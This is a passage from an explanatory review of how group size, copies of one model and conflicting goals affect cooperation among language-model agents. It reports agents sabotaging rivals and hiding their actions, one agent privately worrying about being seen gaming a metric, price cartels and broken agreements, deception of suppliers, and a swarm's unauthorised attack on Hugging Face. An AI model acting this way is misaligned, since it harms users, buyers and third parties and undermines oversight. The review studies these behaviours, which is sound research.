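Willis and colleagues describe their results as signs of risk, not forecasts. Players had only two moves, did not know who had made which move and could not negotiate. The programs stayed fixed during a game, and the users had no brand loyalty or switching costs. The researchers expect that large groups will need support such as reputation systems or communication, but they did not test either. They applied selection only to groups of 4 and 64, so these results cannot show at what group size cooperation breaks down or whether pairs differ from groups of three.

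### Group size and population size

Every game in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* has six players, but the population they come from varies. Each player has 40 units and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributes less than 120 units, all players risk losing everything they have kept. An equal share of the target is 20 units, or 2 per round. Unlike the programs in Willis and colleagues' study, the models decide every round and see what each player has contributed.

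The five models tested included Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B. Gemini almost always contributed exactly 2 units per round, and its groups always reached the target. Qwen usually did the same for nine rounds and then contributed nothing in the last, so groups of six Qwen agents reached the target only 2 percent of the time.

The researchers measured what each model earned in games with every other model. They then used these payoffs to calculate which model would spread if agents copied higher earners. In a population of six, all the agents play in the same game. In a population of 30, each agent plays with five others drawn at random. The table shows which model would dominate in the long run.

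| Risk of losing everything | Population | Leading model and its long-run share | Groups reaching the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | Qwen, 89% | 9% |
| 10% | 30 | Qwen, 100% | 0% |
| 50% | 6 | Qwen, 66% | 28% |
| 50% | 30 | Gemini, 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 6 | Qwen, 47% | 47% |
| 90% | 30 | Gemini, 100% | 100% |

All players in a game share the same fate, so whoever contributes less always earns more than the others in that game. If the risk is 90 percent and a Qwen agent replaces one of six Gemini agents, the group often misses the target. Qwen then earns 9.5 units on average and each Gemini agent earns 9.2, whereas six Gemini agents would have earned 20 each. But if these six agents are the whole population, the Gemini agents see only that Qwen earns slightly more, so they tend to copy it.

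In a population of 30 with one Qwen agent, each Gemini agent plays with it only 17 percent of the time. Gemini agents therefore earn about 18 units on average, nearly twice as much as Qwen, so Qwen is unlikely to spread. Gemini can have this advantage even when the population is not much larger than the group. It becomes the leading model once the population reaches seven agents at 90 percent risk, or eight at 50 percent risk.

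At 10 percent risk, missing the target lowers expected earnings only slightly, so a group would do best by contributing nothing. Its agents could then expect 36 units each. Qwen's agents also miss the target, but they earn only about 19.5 units each.

These findings do not conflict with those of Willis and colleagues, because the two studies varied different things.

| Study | Players per game | Population | Outcome after selection |
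|---|---|---|---|
| Willis and colleagues | 4 | 512 | Moderate to high welfare |
| Willis and colleagues | 64 | 512 | Low welfare in all three games |
| *Cooperation Without Adaptation* | 6 | 6 | Target usually missed |
| *Cooperation Without Adaptation* | 6 | 30 | Target always reached at 50% and 90% risk |

Both studies had their best results with small groups in a larger population. Similarly, in Stewart and Plotkin's theory of repeated games, robust cooperative rules exist when the population is much larger than the group. But the ratio of group size to population size does not explain everything. Groups of six in a population of 30 did far better than groups of 64 in Willis and colleagues' population, even though the groups of 64 were a smaller share of their population (an eighth rather than a fifth). The weaker incentives in large groups could explain this, as could differences between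 the games and models.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* also assumes much stronger selection than Willis and colleagues do. Its agents are as likely to copy another agent that earns one unit more, out of a possible 40, as their users are when the gap is as large as possible. With selection a tenth as strong, Gemini still led in the population of 30 at moderate and high risk, but GPT-5.6 Luna narrowly replaced Qwen as the leader in the population of six.

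Gemini's fixed habit of contributing an equal share happened to suit the games where the risk was 50 percent or more, so its success also does not show that selection favours agents that understand the game. Gemini contributed just as much when there was no risk, although this could only lower its payoff. When the researchers told it that only its own payoff mattered, it almost stopped contributing at zero risk but still contributed its full share at 10 percent risk.

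The winner depends on which models take part and how the prompt describes the game. Without Gemini, GPT-5.6 Luna would take over the population of 30 at 50 and 90 percent risk. Its groups miss the target in about a fifth to a quarter of games. When the researchers removed two hints about an equal split from the prompt, Qwen contributed far more and reached the target. The calculations of which model would spread used only the original prompt.

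The study did not test groups larger than six, but its results suggest one way they could fail. A single Qwen agent reduced the success rate of five Gemini agents from 100 to 37 percent, because a group that aims exactly at the target has no margin for error. If a tenth of all agents skip their last payment, a random group of six has a 53 percent chance of including none of them, while a group of 64 has a 0.1 percent chance, so the larger group would almost always need some agents to contribute more than their share. Five Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, which tended to contribute slightly too much, reached the target every time even with a Qwen agent in the group.

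### Conventions in growing populations

Population size also affects agents that have no conflict of interest. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. The agents remember their last five encounters. No agent has to sacrifice anything for the others, so the game tests only whether a population can settle on a convention.

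Flint and colleagues worked out how likely a model is to choose each word given every possible memory, then used these probabilities to simulate populations of many sizes. They tested four models and eleven pairs of words. In almost all cases, the population eventually agreed on one word.

Individual GPT-4o agents had little initial preference between "White" and "African", but larger populations settled on "African" more consistently. Populations of three did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for populations of ten and 98 percent for populations of 100, and with 1,000 agents the result was practically certain. A few chance choices at the start can decide the outcome in a small population, but in a large one they average out, and small biases in how agents respond to their memories decide it instead.

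The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Sometimes populations also favored a different word than individual agents did. Llama 3.1 agents individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Every simulated population consisted of copies of one model, and any agent could meet any other, so mixed populations or agents with fixed contacts might behave differently.

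In a summary published by City St George's, their university, Flint and colleagues advise testing a range of group sizes, because behaviour can change between the smallest and the largest. That advice also applies to Willis and colleagues' comparison of groups of 4 and 64. However, Flint and colleagues increased only the population, and each game still had two players. Their results are more relevant to agents that need a shared convention, such as who takes the first turn at a resource. A choice between two conventions that appears evenly split among three agents may have the same outcome every time among a thousand.

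## Agents with conflicting goals in shared software and markets

Most of the language-model agents described so far could choose how much to catch or contribute, or which word to use, and could sometimes discuss the choice. Agents that control real software have many more options, including ways to stop one another from working. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which copies of its Claude models had such options. The table shows how many agents took part in the main experiments and whether Anthropic compared groups of different sizes.

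| Experiment | Agents | Comparison of group sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict over one codebase | 3 | None |
| Limited job queue | Not stated | None |
| Building a game | 10 to 80 | Yes |
| Price competition | 3 to 8 | Results not separated by number |
| Searching for software flaws | 45 | Only with agents working separately |
| Group decisions | 4 | Only with one fully informed agent |

### Three agents and one codebase

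Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. The program could end up in only one language, so at most one agent could carry out its instructions. At first, none of them knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model and gave the agents four hours in each episode.

With every model, the agents soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work and defended their own by increasingly aggressive means, including shutting down rival programs and hiding what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds:

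- Force: one agent locked the others out.
- Passivity: all the agents except one gave up.
- Truce: all the agents agreed on how to end the conflict.
- No settlement: the conflict was still going on after four hours.

With Mythos 5, 98 percent of episodes ended in a truce. Sonnet 5 had the second-highest share, according to *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a reader's account of Anthropic's charts. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. In many of the truces, the agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. They apologised in notes attached to the code, removed their harmful programs and asked for a human to step in.

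The 98 percent includes some episodes in which one agent locked the others out and then undid the lockout. Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the same class, also often used force before negotiating. Anthropic concludes that more capable models do not necessarily coordinate better and may resort to force sooner.

A truce can also fail the agents' users. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to test how well the program ran in each language and keep the winner. In one, the agent assigned to Rust expected Rust to win, and in its private reasoning it warned itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The test was less destructive than a fight, but the other two agents conceded and abandoned their users' instructions. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) argues that agents should not be able to decide among themselves whether they have done what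 their users wanted, and that someone with authority over all three could have prevented the conflict by choosing one language at the start.

The same essay points out that the researchers deliberately created the conflict and gave the agents administrator rights. The results therefore show how such conflicts can end, but not how often they occur in ordinary use.

They also don't show whether two agents would have fought less, because Anthropic always used three. A pair might find it easier to stop. An agent that knows it has only one rival also knows who keeps undoing its work, and a truce needs two agents to agree instead of three. If agents accepted a truce independently and with equal probability, each would have to accept 99.3 percent of the time for 98 percent of groups of three to reach one. At that rate, pairs would reach a truce 98.7 percent of the time, groups of ten 93 percent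 and groups of 100 only 51 percent. But copies of one model do not decide independently, so the figures for large groups could be far too low.

### Copies that act alike

Copies of a model tend to do the same thing when they have similar instructions and information, even if they have many options. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their working version of the code the same name. In another experiment, Anthropic asked each agent in a swarm to create something impressive. More than half built one of two kinds of program, although they could talk to one another.

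This similarity affects cooperation even if the payoffs stay the same. Suppose each agent sharing a web service has a 10 percent chance of flooding it in a given minute, and the service fails if more than a quarter of them do. Suppose also that another arrangement, such as a truce, holds only if every agent shows restraint. The table compares agents that decide independently with copies that always make the same choice.

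| Agents | Service fails, independent | Service fails, identical | All show restraint, independent | All show restraint, identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 10% | 66% | 90% |
| 20 | 1% | 10% | 12% | 90% |
| 100 | less than 0.01% | 10% | less than 0.01% | 90% |

In a large group of independent agents, individual choices average out, so the service almost never fails, but the agents almost never all show restraint either. With identical agents, group size makes no difference to either outcome. Copies therefore do better than independent agents when a single dissenter could ruin an arrangement, and worse when a resource could survive a few mistakes but not the same mistake by everyone. Real copies fall somewhere between fully independent and identical.

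The agents using Anthropic's job queue all flooded it with requests. As with the shared web service, this may help one agent, but it doesn't help when all of them do it. The agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted only 117 jobs, or one for every 20,500 requests.

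Anthropic does not say how many agents shared the queue, so the result does not show how many agents it takes to overload a queue. Anthropic suggests giving agents a forum to agree on rules, though this depends on how willing they are to cooperate. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* instead recommends building request limits into the system, so that the system does not rely on the agents' restraint.

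Similar agents don't always cooperate. If two players always make the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma, both do better if that choice is to cooperate. But when Anthropic's agents played a repeated version in which they could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

Anthropic expects agents in the real world to behave less uniformly, because they will have different information and will not all be Claude. When copies of a model work together, a monitor running on the same model may share their mistakes. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson recommends monitoring with a different model, ideally one from a different family.

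### Adding agents to a shared project

Anthropic's one comparison of group sizes used agents whose interests did not conflict. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own computer, and each swarm had a forum and a shared code repository. To change the shared code, an agent submitted a pull request, a proposed change that takes effect only when someone merges it.

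Agents merged a smaller share of their proposals as swarms grew from 10 to 80 agents, and the share fell steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In swarms of 80, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 proposals and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but they merged few of them. The proposals often conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them.

A calculation shows why the number of agents could have this effect. Suppose any two agents' proposals have a 2 percent chance of conflicting. In a swarm of 10, a proposal avoids conflict with the other nine 83 percent of the time. In a swarm of 80, it avoids conflict with the other 79 only 20 percent of the time. If agents keep to their own files and the chance of conflict between two proposals is only 0.1 percent, these figures rise to 99 and 92 percent.

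Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their proposals, but they mostly kept to their own files, and the typical agent wrote nearly all the code in the files it worked on. They avoided conflict by dividing up the project, much as some reinforcement learners in Harvest divided up the map. Only Sonnet 5 agents kept merging most of their proposals while working more on one another's files.

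All the swarms had the same task and the same 12 hours, so larger swarms had more agents working on one project at once. The decline may therefore reflect crowding. It is not evidence of selfishness, since the agents shared a goal.

Neither telling agents which teams to form nor appointing one of them chief executive made much difference. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* suggests that the chief executive failed because it had no power to cancel work or control budgets. The share of merged proposals measures how well agents combined their work, not its quality, and none of the swarms produced a good game.

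Large groups have less trouble when agents do not depend on one another's work. In another experiment, 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum searched 15 software projects for security flaws and found 266. Agents that worked separately, each in an assigned part of the code, found 21. But the group with the forum processed about four times as much text, and about half of the flaws it found were outside the parts assigned to the separate agents. Within those parts, both methods found about the same number of flaws for the same amount of text processed. They had only 12 flaws in common, so each method found some that the other missed. Anthropic did not test smaller groups with a forum, so the experiment does not show whether 45 agents were better than ten.

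Agents with a common goal can also fail because they do not use what each of them knows. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four agents favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. This difference is not an effect of group size alone, because the groups also had to share information.

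More trust would not solve every problem of this kind. In a separate test, an agent chose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 percent. An agent that believes every lone dissenter would do better in the group decision but worse in this test. Agents that share a resource could have the same difficulty deciding whether to believe each other's reports of how much they have used.

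### Sellers that agree on prices

Anthropic's pricing experiment used a Bertrand game, in which sellers of the same product set prices and buyers choose the cheapest. If the sellers have the same costs and compete only once, the price falls to cost even with just two sellers. Sellers who compete repeatedly can keep the price high by threatening a permanent price war.

Suppose n sellers share a total profit of π per round. A seller that slightly undercuts the others takes nearly all of π in that round and earns nothing afterwards. Keeping the agreement is therefore at least as good if

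(π/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ π, which gives δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The critical discount factor is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.67 for three and 0.875 for eight. Larger groups therefore need more patience, as in the one-season fishery.

Anthropic placed three to eight agents in such markets, gave them all the same wholesale price and told each to maximise its own profits. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board.

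Copies of one model may find it easier to agree on prices than the human sellers in the experiments that Barcelo and Capraro cite, and copies with a private channel could also negotiate. Anthropic's experiment shows that groups of more than two can collude, but not how group size affects collusion. Anthropic did not test pairs, and it does not report whether eight sellers took longer to agree than three or charged less.

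Buyers bear the cost of this cooperation. Suppose the wholesale price is $10 and 100 buyers each want one unit, with the most they would pay spread evenly between $10 and $20. At a competitive price of $10, all of them buy and gain $5 each on average, or $500 in total. At $15, the sellers' most profitable price, only 50 buy. The sellers' profit rises from zero to $250, while the buyers' total gain falls by $375 to $125.

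This agreement would earn eight sellers about $31 each, or three sellers $83 each. The buyers would lose the same amount either way, but a researcher who looked only at the sellers' payoffs would record perfect cooperation.

### Agreements made and broken

The company Andon Labs uses a simulation to test how language models run a business over a long period. In the single-player version, a model starts with $500 and a vending machine and tries to make as much money as possible in a simulated year. In the competitive version, several models run machines at the same location and can message and trade with one another.

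The table summarises price agreements in four rounds of the competition in 2026. The sources are Claude World for February, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* for June, Inc. Russia for July, and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) for September.

| Round | Competitors | Price agreements |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 and three others | Opus 4.6 recruited all three rivals |
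| June | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Only Fable 5 initiated collusion |
| July | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six games |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None |

Many of the July agreements did not last. Inc. Russia describes one case in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle, when the wholesale price was $1.50. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5 saw its water sales fall to zero overnight and matched the new price the next day. Sol then complained to the simulated management, which accepted complaints but never acted on them.

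Three sellers that kept to this agreement would each earn 65 cents on a third of the bottles. A seller that undercut the other two by a cent would earn 64 cents on nearly every bottle, almost three times as much, until they responded. Customers gained little from the broken promise, because they still paid 64 cents more than wholesale.

Across all the July games, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, which cites Andon Labs' post. TechFeed reports that Sol finished with the most money, $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi with $3,200. Andon Labs' researchers acknowledged that the models knew they were in a simulation and that the results were closer to individual observations than a firm comparison of the models.

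Training can affect how much agents collude even when the number of sellers stays the same. Anderson reports that Anthropic attributed the cartels and deception to business training and to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. Anderson writes that these behaviours disappeared when Anthropic removed this training for Opus 4.8. However, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the model still joined cartels, though less than its predecessors did.

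The September round had three sellers and no collusion. The next table compares the models' average final balances in that round with their balances in the single-player version.

| Model | Alone (six runs) | With two competitors (four games) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

Each model earned less when it had competitors, as expected if rivals take customers and push prices down. But the two versions of the simulation also differ in other ways, since the models can trade with one another only in the competitive version. The models did not form a cartel, but all three deceived suppliers. For example, Opus 5.5 invented price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for.

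Agents have also cooperated against outsiders in real systems. Anderson recounts that in 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents secretly coordinated an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under other agents' direction made them more likely to defer to the group.
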